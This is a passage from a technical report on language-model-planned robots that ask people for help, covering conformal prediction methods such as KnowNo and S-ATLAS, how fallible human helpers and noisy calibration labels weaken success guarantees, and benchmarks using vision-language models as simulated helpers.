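Ivanova and colleagues also tested LofreeCP, a conformal method for models whose word probabilities aren't available. It has the model answer the same prompt many times and estimates uncertainty from how often each answer appears, how similar the answers are in meaning and how spread out they are. The researchers calibrated each method on 100 examples with a target of 80 percent and tested it on 800. The table shows how often the robot asked.

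| Method and model | Clear instruction (%) | Depends on preference (%) | Common sense (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour | Don't ask | Ask | Don't ask | Don't ask |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 (8B) | 52 | 50 | 52 | 52 |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22 | 18 | 27 | 19 |
| LofreeCP, Llama 3 (8B) | 75 | 77 | 77 | 81 |

None of these combinations distinguishes the tasks that need a question from those that don't. With LofreeCP and GPT-4, the robot asks slightly less often when the answer depends on the user's preference than when the instruction is clear. With KnowNo and GPT-4, the robot never asks, and the prediction sets contain only 9 percent of the intended keywords when the instruction is clear and 2 percent when the answer depends on preference.

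Ivanova and colleagues attribute the lack of questions to overconfidence, because GPT models give the top option a much higher probability than the rest. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because a model that is often confident and wrong gives low probabilities to the correct options in the calibration set, which lowers the threshold and should make the robot ask more. This happened with GPT-3.5 in the original KnowNo study.

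Two differences in the set-up may explain more. The prompts offer only options A to D, without KnowNo's "an option not listed here", so the correct action can be missing from the list, and no threshold can then include it. The calibration data also count every plausible object as correct when the answer depends on preference. If either mug counts as correct, calibration can set a threshold that keeps only the model's highest-scoring option, but in the test only the mug the user had in mind is correct.

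The results therefore suggest that the method is sensitive to how people build the options and label the calibration set. They are weaker evidence that the theory fails. When Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo on 300 of its original tasks with a newer version of GPT-3.5, it succeeded in 79 percent and asked for help in about 85 percent, close to the figures originally reported. LofreeCP, which can work with closed models because it uses repeated sampling instead of word probabilities, succeeded in only 14 percent of the same tasks.

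### One prediction set for each robot in a team

A team of robots could use KnowNo by treating them as one large robot, but the number of options grows too quickly. If each robot can do 28 things, two robots have 28² = 784 joint options, and three have almost 22,000. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) avoids this with a planner called S-ATLAS, in which the robots choose one after another and each receives a list of the earlier choices. Two robots then have only 28 + 28 = 56 options to score per step.

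S-ATLAS gives each robot its own prediction set, so a person can tell which one needs help. The guarantee still covers the whole mission because S-ATLAS extends KnowNo's rule by scoring each calibration mission by the lowest probability of a correct action for any robot at any step.

Wang and colleagues tested teams of up to 15 robots on 110 simulated household missions. With GPT-3.5 and a target of 90 percent, 94.6 percent of the plans were correct, and the robots asked for help with 4.4 percent of their decisions. Raising the target to 95 percent increased these figures to 96.6 and 8.1 percent. The robots asked more often with the Llama models. At the 90 percent target, the help rate was 8.9 percent with Llama 3 (8B) and 25 percent with the older Llama 2 (7B).

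These help rates are far lower than KnowNo's partly because they are measured per decision, and many decisions are routine. Ten robots acting for five steps make 50 decisions, so a rate of 4.4 percent means about two questions per mission. The missions also specify what should go where, so the robots' uncertainty is mostly about how to do the job rather than what the user wants.

S-ATLAS can also have the robots help one another. When a robot's prediction set contains more than one option, the robots can restart the step, choosing in a different order, and ask a person for help only after a fixed number of attempts. In one example, a water bottle was in a closed fridge, and the first robot's set contained both going to the bottle and going to the fridge. When another robot chose first in the new order, its set contained only going to the fridge. Reordering worked in two of the five cases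 Wang and colleagues examined, with one new order allowed in each.

The team argues that new orders don't affect the guarantee because the order of the robots can vary in the calibration data too. But the team keeps a new order because it removes the doubt, and the calibration data weren't selected that way. A model can be confident and wrong in the new order, so repeated attempts could stop the robot from asking some necessary questions. The main test of success rates didn't allow new attempts, so it doesn't show whether they affect the guarantee.

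The proof for S-ATLAS has the same condition as KnowNo's. It assumes "users who faithfully provide help" and requires the user to choose the option with the highest probability if several would work.

### Training a planner to need fewer questions

KnowNo and S-ATLAS take the language model as it is and calibrate it afterwards. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, train the model with the prediction sets in mind. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving the correct action a high probability, but it takes no account of whether a wrong action also passes the threshold and causes a question. They add a penalty for that:

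loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

The penalty is the amount by which the probability of the most likely wrong action exceeds the threshold, and λ (lambda) sets its weight. The penalty applies only if the correct action's probability is also above the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.30, the correct action has a probability of 0.55 and the wrong one 0.40, the penalty is 0.10. If the correct action were at 0.20, there would be almost no penalty, and training would focus on raising that probability first. In practice, the penalty increases gradually around the threshold so that the model can learn from small changes.

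The threshold depends on the model, which changes during training, so the program recalculates the threshold at regular intervals from a calibration set. After training, the robot uses the standard conformal calculation, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

Wang and colleagues report that their training method produces smaller prediction sets and lower help rates than ordinary training or an earlier method that also used conformal prediction. They tested it mainly in a simple grid world where each mission has a known correct plan. This kind of training can remove questions that come from the model's poor judgement, but it can't teach the model which mug a particular person wants. If the training data label only one mug as correct for an ambiguous instruction, the model may learn to choose that mug without asking.

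## What happens to the guarantee when the helper can be wrong

KnowNo's guarantee depends on a person who always answers correctly. Ren and colleagues don't estimate how far the success rate would fall if the person were sometimes wrong, so the rough estimate below is this report's own, based on their published figures.

### A success formula for a fallible helper

Let *a* be the helper's accuracy (η in Rosenthal and colleagues' notation) and *r* the response rate (their α). A task is "covered" if the prediction set contains the correct option, and "asked" if the set has more than one option, which makes the robot ask.

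If a task is covered but not asked, the robot does the right thing unaided. If it is covered and asked, the robot succeeds only if the person replies and the reply is correct, which has probability *ra*. So

success = P(covered and not asked) + ra × P(covered and asked)

The two kinds of covered task add up to P(covered), which gives

success = P(covered) − (1 − ra) × P(covered and asked)

With an oracle helper, *ra* is 1, so the last term disappears and the original guarantee remains. The formula assumes that the helper is equally accurate on every covered question, that a task fails if nobody answers, and that an uncovered task fails whatever the helper does.

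For the mobile robot in the office kitchen, 87 percent of plans were correct and the robot asked for help in 67 percent of tasks. Ren and colleagues don't report the share of tasks that were covered and in which the robot asked, but it must be between 54 and 67 percent, because only 13 percent of tasks were uncovered. These limits give a range for the share of plans that would be correct if the helper could be wrong.

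| Helper accuracy | Response rate | ra | Correct plans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 87 |
| 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 80–82 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 68–72 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 62–67 |
| Never asks | – | – | 62 |

The target was 85 percent, so the robot had only two percentage points to spare. It needs correct answers to about 97 percent of its requests to be sure of staying above the target, so a helper who always replies but is right only 90 percent of the time isn't reliable enough.

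Asking may do worse than never asking once *ra* falls below about 0.63, and under these assumptions it must do worse below about 0.54. Asking improves the success rate only if *ra* is above the break-even value, which is how often the robot's own first choice is correct in the covered tasks where it asks.

The robot could also act on its first choice when nobody replies. With an accuracy of 0.9 and a response rate of 0.8, this would raise the lower figure from 68 to about 77 percent. But the robot would then act without permission on choices it was unsure about, which could be dangerous if, for example, it chose to put a metal bowl in a microwave.

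### Wrong answers and missing answers

A helper's accuracy and response rate are interchangeable in the formula, but shortfalls in each cause different failures in a kitchen. A helper who is always right but answers only 72 percent of requests produces the same success rate as one who always answers but is right only 72 percent of the time. The robot stands still in up to 19 percent of tasks with the first helper, and does the wrong thing in up to 19 percent with the second.

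A careless helper can also make the robot's existing failures worse. If the correct option is missing from the list, KnowNo relies on the person to notice and halt the robot. The task then fails, but the robot doesn't heat, spill or throw away anything. A person who assumes one of the options must be right will pick one, and the robot will carry out the wrong action.

For the mobile robot, up to 13 percent of tasks could change from a halt to a wrong action in this way. The success rate would stay the same because both count as failures. Detecting the change requires reporting halts and wrong actions separately.

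### Why a stricter target can backfire

A user who knows that the helper makes mistakes might try to compensate by setting a higher target. This produces larger prediction sets, which cover more tasks but also lead to more questions, and each extra question is another chance for the helper to be wrong.

CoFineLLM, by Wang and colleagues, gives figures for estimating the trade-off. In its grid-world tests of a model with ordinary training, raising the target from 85 to 96 percent increased the share of missions with a correct plan only from 96.1 to 98.8 percent, while the share in which the robot needed help rose from 23.7 to 62.2 percent.

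The table combines their figures with the formula above, on the assumption that the robot asks one question in each mission where it needs help and that the helper always replies.

| Target (%) | Missions that need help (%) | Success, perfect helper (%) | Success, 95% accurate (%) | Success, 90% accurate (%) | Success, 80% accurate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 23.7 | 96.1 | 94.9 | 93.7 | 91.4 |
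| 90 | 40.0 | 97.3 | 95.3 | 93.3 | 89.3 |
| 96 | 62.2 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 86.4 |

The strictest target is still the best choice when the helper is right 95 percent of the time, but it is the worst at 90 percent. The order reverses at about 93 percent. Some missions probably involve several questions, and the helper would then have to be even more accurate for the strictest target to be the best choice.

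One possible repair is to limit how often the robot asks as well as how often it misses the correct option. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) presents a method that tests candidate settings against both limits, because controlling missed options alone can lead the robot to ask too often. Suppose a setting gives at least 90 percent coverage and the robot asks in at most 30 percent of tasks. If the helper answers 90 percent of requests correctly, the formula guarantees a success rate of at least 90 − (0.1 × 30) = 87 percent. However, a weak model may have no setting that satisfies both limits, and someone still has to measure *ra*.

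### How errors build up over several steps

If a task needs *k* questions, the helper has to answer all of them correctly. If its errors are independent, the probability of that is (ra)^k. In KnowNo's food-sorting test, the robot placed three toys and asked for help at 58 percent of steps. If each toy took one step, the robot asked about 1.7 questions per trial.

With a helper who was always right, 76 percent of the plans were correct. A helper who is wrong once in ten questions could cause up to another 17 percent of trials to fail, leaving at least 59 percent correct, well above the 41 percent for a robot that never asks. But asking is certain to beat never asking only if the helper is right at least 80 percent of the time, a stricter requirement than the 63 percent for single-step kitchen tasks.

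Teams of robots are more exposed to the helper's mistakes because their missions contain more decisions. When Wang and colleagues raised the target from 90 to 95 percent for the multi-robot planner S-ATLAS with GPT-3.5, mission success rose by two percentage points, but a mission of 50 decisions would then need about four questions instead of two. If any wrong answer ruins the mission, the extra questions cause more failures than they prevent once the helper is wrong more than about 1 percent of the time.

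With the older Llama 2 (7B), the help rate at the 95 percent target was 40 percent, or 20 questions in a mission of that length. A helper with 99 percent accuracy would answer all 20 correctly only 82 percent of the time.

After a wrong answer, the threshold also no longer guarantees anything about the robot's next choice, because the calibration examples contain only correct earlier decisions. S-ATLAS notes in its proof that without faithful help "a distribution shift may occur".

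A mistake that is easy to undo, such as a toy on the wrong plate, can still affect later decisions, because the planner adds each decision to the text the language model reads at the next step. If a person absent-mindedly puts a donut with the foods they like, the model may treat this as evidence of their taste and become more confident about the wrong plate for the Skittles. The robot might then stop asking for help when it most needs correction.

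### How accurately people choose from a list

The question is both how good a helper has to be and how well people choose from a short list that a machine gives them.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two models of a person choosing from a prediction set. An "expert verifier" always picks the right option if the set contains it, and a "random guesser" picks each option with equal probability. KnowNo's proof assumes the expert verifier. With a random guesser, the kitchen robot would do worse than if it never asked. Every question offers at least two options, so the guesser is right at most half of the time, and the share of correct plans can't exceed 60 percent.

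Real people fall somewhere in between. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, recruited 600 paid participants for three tasks:

- **Objects:** naming an object photographed from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds.
- **Emotions:** choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment from a list of ten.
- **Names:** deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to, such as a company or an athlete.

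Some participants had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers matched how often the two kinds of list contained the answer and told people that rate. In all three tasks, people did better with conformal sets, which were shorter on average but longer when the model was less certain.

The absolute scores are less encouraging for a robot. In the emotion task, the conformal sets contained the right answer 91.8 percent of the time, but people chose it only 59.1 percent of the time. When the right answer was in the set, people picked it at most about 64 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 56.9 percent when Cresswell and colleagues used larger sets, averaging 2.77 options instead of 2.49. With three options every time, it was 55.4 percent.

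These figures probably overstate how well people would answer a robot's questions. They include lists with a single option, where people were most accurate and conformal sets helped them most. KnowNo asks a person only when its list has more than one option, and people were less accurate and slower with longer lists.

Participants also tended to stay within the list, though they could choose any answer. In the emotion task they picked from it 92 percent of the time, almost exactly its stated coverage. The two figures could match even if people left the list on the wrong occasions, rejecting some lists that contained the right answer and accepting some that didn't. If a person accepted a list without the right answer, a robot that should have stopped would carry on.

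The model's first choice was correct 67.2 percent of the time in the emotion task, more often than the people with lists were. The model alone was also more accurate than they were in the names task, but not in the object task. If a robot were more accurate than its helper on the questions it asks, asking would lower its success rate.

Still, judging a stranger's emotion is quite different from answering "Which bowl did you mean?" The person who gave the order has information the robot lacks, so 59 percent is probably much too low an estimate for that question. It may be more realistic for questions that also require judgment, such as whether a sponge is too dirty to keep. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that researchers still lack a deep understanding of how people use prediction sets. It suggests that coverage may matter less to people than other properties,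 such as the information that a set's size conveys.

### Calibrating on the answers people give

Ren and colleagues imagine that a robot could eventually collect its calibration examples at home by having the user state their true intentions. Ordinary people would then supply the labels and get some of them wrong. Conformal prediction copes fairly well with many kinds of these errors, which statisticians call *label noise*.

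In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) used 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They took the majority vote as the truth but calibrated on the labels of a single person, who disagreed with the majority on about 5 percent of images. Coverage rose to about 93 percent, above the 90 percent target, and the prediction sets grew.

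This happens because the model usually gives a wrong label a low probability. In the earlier example with nine calibration scenes and a target of 80 percent, the robot kept options with a probability of at least 0.30. Suppose someone mislabels the easiest of those scenes, and the model gave the wrong label a probability of only 0.03. The eighth-lowest nonconformity score rises from 0.70 to 0.90, so the threshold falls to 0.10. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.75 and the metal one 0.15, the robot would have acted under the old threshold, but it now keeps both options and asks for help.

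This protection fails when the labeller and the model make the same mistake. In a simulation with ten categories, Einbinder and colleagues changed the labels of 5 percent of examples from rare categories to the most common one, in both the training and calibration data, and coverage fell below the target. In a household, a person who almost always wants the top drawer might absent-mindedly label it as correct even when they wanted the middle one. If the model also favours top drawers, the wrong labels look plausible, the threshold stays high and the robot doesn't ask.

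There is no general guarantee that coverage will hold when labels are wrong. Einbinder and colleagues prove that for any labels that differ from the truth, some way of scoring the options will reduce coverage. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that noise can raise or lower coverage, depending on how the scores are distributed.

Several methods correct for noise of a known size. The crudest is to raise the target by about the error rate, for example from 90 to 95 percent if 5 percent of labels may be wrong. With a 90 percent target, this fails if 10 percent or more of labels may be wrong, because the new target would be at least 100 percent. Einbinder and colleagues also doubt that the correction is very useful, because the size of the noise is hard to estimate. (They print the correction with the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.)

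A less wasteful correction works backwards from the noisy labels. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives a version for labels that a random choice among *k* options replaces with probability ε:

true coverage = (noisy coverage − ε × average set size / k) / (1 − ε)

Noisy coverage is the share of calibration examples whose given label is in the prediction set. Some of those labels are random and are in the set only by chance, so their share is subtracted when calculating true coverage. Suppose there are five options, sets contain two on average, and 10 percent of labels are random. A random label then has a 0.4 chance of being in the set, so a noisy coverage of 85 percent means a true coverage of (0.85 − 0.1 × 0.4) / 0.9 = 90 percent. Because true coverage is higher than noisy coverage, the robot can stop lowering its threshold earlier and ask fewer questions.

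The formula needs ε, and it assumes that mistakes don't depend on the scene. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) derives corrections of this kind but acknowledges that in general mistakes do depend on the scene. For example, people are more likely to confuse two similar mugs than a mug and a kettle. Another approach is to remove the mistakes first. In *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026), cleaning the labels of the same photographs produced smaller prediction sets at every calibration set size tested.

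### Why good coverage does not repair a bad answer

All of these methods protect coverage, the first term in the success formula. They do not address wrong answers from the helper after the robot starts work, and uncorrected noise worsens the second term because it makes the robot ask for help more often.

*SCOPE* (2026) provides an extreme case. In it, a language model judges which of two texts is better and abstains when unsure. When the researchers randomly flipped up to 20 percent of the calibration labels, the error rate among the judgments the model gave stayed below the 10 percent limit. But at 20 percent noise, the model abstained from almost every judgment in many tests. The paper calls this "the desirable failure mode". That is fair for a program that can leave a question unanswered. But when a household robot abstains, it passes the question to a person, who may be the same person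 who mislabelled the calibration examples.

A more direct repair would be to calibrate on outcomes. During calibration, the robot would ask the actual helper, act on the answer, and count the task as a success only if the result was right. The measured success rate would then include the helper's mistakes, but calibration would be harder. Conformal calibration is simple partly because lowering the threshold never removes an option, and so never reduces coverage. Lowering it can reduce success with a fallible helper, as the table of stricter targets shows, so there may be no threshold that reaches the user's target. A result obtained with one household member also may not hold for another.

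### Checking the answer before acting on it

A robot can also treat an answer as a claim that might be false. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents GAVA, a method for handling a person's corrections, such as "the saltshaker is in cabinet 2". The robot accepts the claim, rejects it, inspects the place in question, or asks the speaker to clarify, depending on which option has the lowest expected loss.

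Let π be the probability that the claim is true. If a false claim costs C_FA when the robot accepts it, and a true claim costs C_TR when the robot rejects it, the expected losses are

accept = (1 − π) × C_FA

reject = π × C_TR

The loss from asking depends on the speaker. It has three parts:

ask = C_ask + (1 − γ) × min(accept, reject) + γ × (1 − η) × [π × C_TR + (1 − π) × C_FA]

C_ask is the cost of asking the question. The next part covers replies that don't settle the matter, which occur with probability 1 − γ. The robot then accepts or rejects, whichever has the lower expected loss. The last part covers replies that settle the matter wrongly, where η is the probability that a reply that settles the matter is correct. So γ roughly corresponds to the response rate and η to helper accuracy.

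Finally, the loss from inspecting is

inspect = C_inspect + (1 − ρ) × min(accept, reject, ask)

where ρ is the probability that looking settles the matter. In the experiments ρ is 1, because the simulator always gives a complete and truthful list of what is in the place the robot inspects.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot that has to put a saltshaker in a drawer. A simulated person tells it that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The robot has no evidence either way, so π is 0.5, and each kind of mistake has a penalty of 1. Accepting and rejecting the claim therefore both have an expected loss of 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for asking a perfect speaker and 0.10 for inspecting, so the robot goes to look. The cabinet is closed, and the robot can't see whether the saltshaker is inside. It opens the cabinet, finds a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

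Suppose the robot couldn't inspect the cabinet and the helper's replies were sometimes unclear or wrong. If 70 percent of replies settle the matter and 90 percent of those are correct, the loss from asking rises from 0.25 to 0.47, with unclear replies adding 0.15 and wrong ones 0.07. That is only slightly below the 0.5 loss from guessing. If the figures are 45 and 80 percent, the loss from asking is about 0.62, so the robot should guess instead and, as in the kitchen example, an unreliable helper is worse than none.

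### The test with fallible speakers

Cheng and colleagues used these reliability levels, and a higher one of 95 and 98 percent, in 340 scenarios from a text-based household simulator. They paired each true claim with a false one about the same object, and the programs they compared had no access to the correct answer. The penalty was 1 unit for an action, 0.75, 1.75 or 3 for a question, and 6 for each wrong decision to accept or reject a claim.

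When GAVA had the speaker's true reliability, it made no wrong decisions. A version that assumed a perfect speaker was wrong in 7.6 percent of scenarios. This is probably because inspecting a closed cabinet can take two actions, so asking, with a penalty of 1.75, looks like the better choice if the answer is sure to be right. The version with the true reliability inspected first in 306 of the 340 scenarios and asked first in 10.

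The difference in total cost is less certain. The version that knew the speaker's reliability had a total cost 0.41 units lower per scenario on average (p = 0.035). After correction for four comparisons, the p-value rose to 0.104, above the usual limit of 0.05, and Cheng and colleagues describe the evidence as only nominal. The two versions had equal costs at 48 of the 85 starting points. The version that assumed a perfect speaker had the lower total cost when the speaker was very reliable and the cost assigned to each question was lowest.

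Being able to inspect made a much larger difference. GAVA cost 1.80 units less per scenario than a version that had the speaker's true reliability but could only accept, reject or ask. In that comparison, the robot had no information about where objects usually are. Cheng and colleagues also gave GAVA an estimate of π based on where objects had been in training, so that it could accept plausible claims without looking. It then cost less than before and made four mistakes in 340 scenarios. When both versions had the same estimates of π in a repeat with 308 other scenarios, they could no longer show that inspecting was better than asking a speaker of known reliability.

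The speakers in all these tests were simulated. A program decided whether each reply was useful and correct, using probabilities that the researchers chose, and GAVA was given those probabilities instead of having to learn them. The false claims didn't have to resemble people's mistakes. A real robot would have to estimate a person's reliability from a few answers, and its camera might miss a saltshaker behind a plate. Every version completed every task, because the robot could recover from a wrong location by searching elsewhere, so the tests measured wasted effort and wrong decisions rather than failed tasks.

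When a reply resolves the ambiguity, GAVA follows it without weighing it against the robot's prior beliefs, a simplification that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Weighing the two can change the decision. Suppose a robot assigns a 75 percent probability to the plastic bowl being the right one and 15 percent to the metal bowl, and the person chooses metal. If the person is right 90 percent of the time, metal is now more likely (0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135, against 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075). If the person is right 80 percent of the time, plastic is still slightly more likely (0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, against 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12). This assumes that the robot's probabilities are accurate, which is often untrue of language models, so checking again would be easier to justify than overruling the person.

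The robot can check some answers by inspection, but not all. It can open a cabinet to look for a saltshaker, but it can't see which bowl someone had in mind. People are probably more reliable about their own wishes than about where they last saw the salt, so the robot can check many of the answers they are most likely to get wrong. Even when the answer is a preference, the robot may be able to check a relevant fact, such as whether the chosen bowl is metal, before it starts the microwave.

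## Language models in the role of the helper

A scripted helper such as DialFRED's can answer only the questions its designers expected, whereas a language model can answer almost any question, so the robot can word its questions freely. The model still needs facts to answer from, which usually come from the simulator.

In Ask-to-Act, a 2025 task by Ramrakhya and colleagues, a robot receives an ambiguous order to fetch an object and has to find out which one the person means. The robot can ask only a few kinds of yes-or-no question, which can be answered without a live model, and the task doesn't use one as the helper. Later projects used a live model to allow open questions, and their designers had to decide what the model should know.

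### What the model receives and what it may tell the robot

*Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Collaborative Instance Navigation, or CoIN, a task in which a person gives a simulated robot a short order such as "Find the picture". The home contains about five other objects of the same kind. The helper is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. It receives a sharp picture of the target, which the robot never gets.

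Giving the model only a picture of the target limits what it can leak to the robot. Without a map, it can't provide a route, however the robot phrases its question. It can only describe what is in the picture, such as a black frame or a sofa underneath. Earlier researchers had given a language model a written description of the target instead, but Taioli and colleagues argue that a description may omit the detail the robot needs. In their example, a portrait's description might not mention that the man in it is shirtless.

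*Ask When It Pays* gives its helper much more information and controls what the helper may pass on. The robot must choose one of four types of question, and each type has its own restrictions, source of facts and penalty for asking.

| Question | What the answer is based on | What the answer leaves out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the target look like? | A written description of it | Rooms and routes | 0.182 |
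| Which room is it in? | A record of rooms and their objects | Appearance | 0.162 |
| Which way should I go? | A video of the first 4 metres of the shortest path, and facts from the floor map | Coordinates, distances, compass headings and lists of actions | 0.240 |
| Is this the target? | The robot's current view and a geometric check | Anything beyond yes, no or a short reason for a no | 0.103 |

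To set the costs, the researchers had a small language model label 18,385 instructions, conversations and object descriptions from existing navigation datasets. It judged how much each kind of clue would narrow a search, and more informative clues cost more. A successful task then scores

e^(−total cost)

instead of 1, and a failed task scores 0. A robot that asks one question about the room, one about the way and one to confirm the target has a total cost of 0.505, so its success counts as 0.60.

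These costs measure how much the robot learns, which may differ from how much it inconveniences the person. Confirmation has the lowest cost, but getting up to look at a laptop may be more tiresome for a person than calling out "upstairs, on the left".

In *Ask to Evolve*, the helper model has the robot's position and camera views, the target's location, the shortest path and a map. It must turn this information into ordinary directions that use landmarks, and the robot receives only those directions. In one run, the robot asks where to look for a decorative plant. The helper directs it past the dining table to a leafy plant in a tall white pot, and recommends the open aisle to the right of the table.

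Someone standing beside the robot could easily give that answer, but someone in another room would have to know which doorway the robot was in and which way it was facing. Natural wording makes the helper sound like a person but doesn't limit it to what a person would know.

### How CoIN's robot decides whether to ask

The CoIN robot uses a method called AIUTA, which questions itself before it questions the user:

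1. When the robot's detector finds a possible target, a vision-language model describes it from the robot's camera image.
2. A language model writes questions about missing details, and the vision-language model answers them from the same image.
3. The language model turns the details into checks such as "Is the wall light blue?" The vision-language model answers yes, no or "I don't know", and the robot discards details it is unsure about.
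4. The language model scores the match between the remaining description and what the user has said so far, from 0 to 10. At 7 or above, the robot stops at the object. Below 5, it moves on. In between, it asks the user a question.

In step 3, the robot measures uncertainty by entropy, as VNLA's agent does, but divides the entropy by its maximum for three answers (ln 3), so the result runs from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.75 counts as uncertain. If the model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the result is 0.36 and the robot keeps the detail. If the probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the result is 0.82 and the robot discards the detail.

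The same small vision-language model, LLaVA 1.6, describes what the robot sees and answers in place of the user. This could make communication artificially easy. If the model tends to call teal "blue", it will do so in both roles, and its descriptions of the robot's view and the target will match. A person who calls the same color "green" could confuse the robot.

### Success with and without questions

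The table compares success rates for robots that can and can't ask. The rows come from different tasks with different distance limits, so success rates can only be compared within a row. CoIN's question counts cover only successful runs.

| Test | Without asking (%) | With asking (%) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIN, familiar kinds of object | 0.36 | 7.42 | 1.67 |
| CoIN, familiar kinds under other names | 0.00 | 14.38 | 1.36 |
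| CoIN, new kinds of object | 0.00 | 6.67 | 1.13 |
| *Ask When It Pays*, 500 tasks | 20.0 | 35.3 | 3.57 |
| *Ask to Evolve*, 100 route-following tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 86 | 100 | 1.66 |
| *Ask to Evolve*, same tasks, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 55 | 98 | 3.21 |

Robots that ask do better in every row, but most of the comparisons change something else as well.

In CoIN, the robot that doesn't ask is VLFM, the navigation program AIUTA is built on. It gets only the kind of object to look for, so it can't know which picture the user wants. It also lacks AIUTA's self-checks. VLFM stopped at an object of the right kind, whether or not it was the one the user wanted, in fewer than 5 percent of tasks in each group. AIUTA found the object the user wanted more often than that, so its advantage can't come only from choosing better among the objects where VLFM stops.

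On another set of tasks, Taioli and colleagues removed the robot's self-questioning but still let it ask the user questions. Success fell from 14.47 to 8.55 percent, although the robot asked the user more questions (2.69 per task instead of 1.68). They did not test a robot that questions itself but never asks the user, which would isolate the helper's contribution.

In *Ask When It Pays*, the robot that can't ask questions gets a full description of the target at the start, but it still finds the target less often than a robot that starts with only "Find a laptop" and asks questions. This suggests that knowing where to search is more useful than knowing what the laptop looks like.

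The weighted scores, which penalize questions, are harder to interpret. They are 21.4 with questions and 14.2 without. Under the formula, a robot that asks nothing incurs no penalty, so its weighted score should equal its success rate of 20.0. The score would be 14.2 if each success were penalized for one question about appearance and one about the room (20.0 × e^(−0.344)). Perhaps the researchers penalized this robot for the description it received at the start. Without that penalty, asking improves the weighted score by only 1.4 points.

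More questions don't necessarily help, even when the answers are good. The researchers also tested an earlier navigation agent, GTA, with the same helper. When GTA could ask freely, it asked 8.25 questions per task and succeeded in 26.7 percent of tasks. When it had to take the costs into account, it asked 3.44 questions per task and succeeded in 26.0 percent.

The *Ask to Evolve* comparison is the best controlled, because the same robot does the same 100 tasks with and without the helper. The weaker model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, gains much more from the helper. With help, it succeeds almost as often as GPT-6 Astra, although it asks about twice as many questions.

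The robot from *Ask to Evolve* also completed all of the 100 CoIN tasks it attempted, asking an average of 2.83 questions per task. Its success rate is much higher than AIUTA's, but the two robots had different helpers as well as different models. AIUTA's helper had only a picture, while the newer robot's helper could also give directions along the shortest path. There is no result for the newer robot on CoIN without questions, or with a helper that has only the picture.

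### How much the robot gains from confirmation and progress reports

A robot can use its questions to check whether it has arrived. *Ask to Evolve* tests how much this matters by making the robot stop for good the first time it asks for this confirmation. Before then, the robot can still ask for directions or a description.

| Task | No questions (%) | Stops at first request for confirmation (%) | All questions allowed (%) |
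|---|---|---|---|
| Following a route (R2R) | 86 | 90 | 100 |
| Following a detailed route (RxR) | – | 95 | 100 |
| Finding an object (HM3D v2) | – | 89 | 100 |
| Finding an object (HM3D-OVON) | – | 69 | 100 |

On the first task, the robot loses 10 of the 14 points it gained by asking. On the last task, success falls by 31 points. The test is somewhat harsh, because a robot that asks "Is this it?" may be in doubt, and without a helper it might keep looking instead of stopping. Even so, much of the benefit seems to come from a helper that can tell the robot it hasn't finished.

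A program that has the coordinates of both the robot and the target can easily give this kind of help. The last task requires the robot to stop within 25 centimetres of an approved viewpoint. A person could confirm that the robot has found the right plant, but probably couldn't tell whether it was standing in the right spot. In Ask4Help, where the limit was a much looser one metre, people often stopped too soon.

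*Ask When It Pays* restricts what the helper can say, but its robot also gets information from outside the conversation. After the robot asks for directions, its control program stores the position the hint was based on. According to the prompts in the paper's appendix, the program then reports after each move whether the robot is making progress towards that position, and can also report that the robot is close enough to stop. A person who gives directions and then returns to another task provides no such updates.

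The control program in *Ask When It Pays* also makes the robot ask for directions when it has travelled for a while without asking and is still far from the goal. To judge that distance, the program presumably needs the goal's location from the simulator. The robot that can't ask receives neither the hints nor the progress reports, so some of the 15-point gain from asking may come from help that wasn't in the answers.

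### Wrong answers from a model with the right picture

A model with privileged information can still misread it. A script that looks up an object's colour in a table will always give the colour listed there, but a vision-language model has to recognize the colour in an image, and it may get it wrong or describe an object that isn't there.

The best evidence comes from QAsk-Nav, a 2026 benchmark by Zorzi and colleagues that revises CoIN. Five people compared CoIN's written descriptions of its targets with new ones for half of the data and marked any that contained invented or imprecise details.

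| Who checked the descriptions | CoIN's descriptions with problems (%) | QAsk-Nav's descriptions with problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 53.0 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.8 | 2.0 |

People found problems in more than half of CoIN's descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the new descriptions, also checked both sets. It found fewer problems than people did in the new descriptions and more in CoIN's. A model may undercount problems in its own work, although the difference between the model's counts and people's is small here compared with the gap between the two benchmarks.

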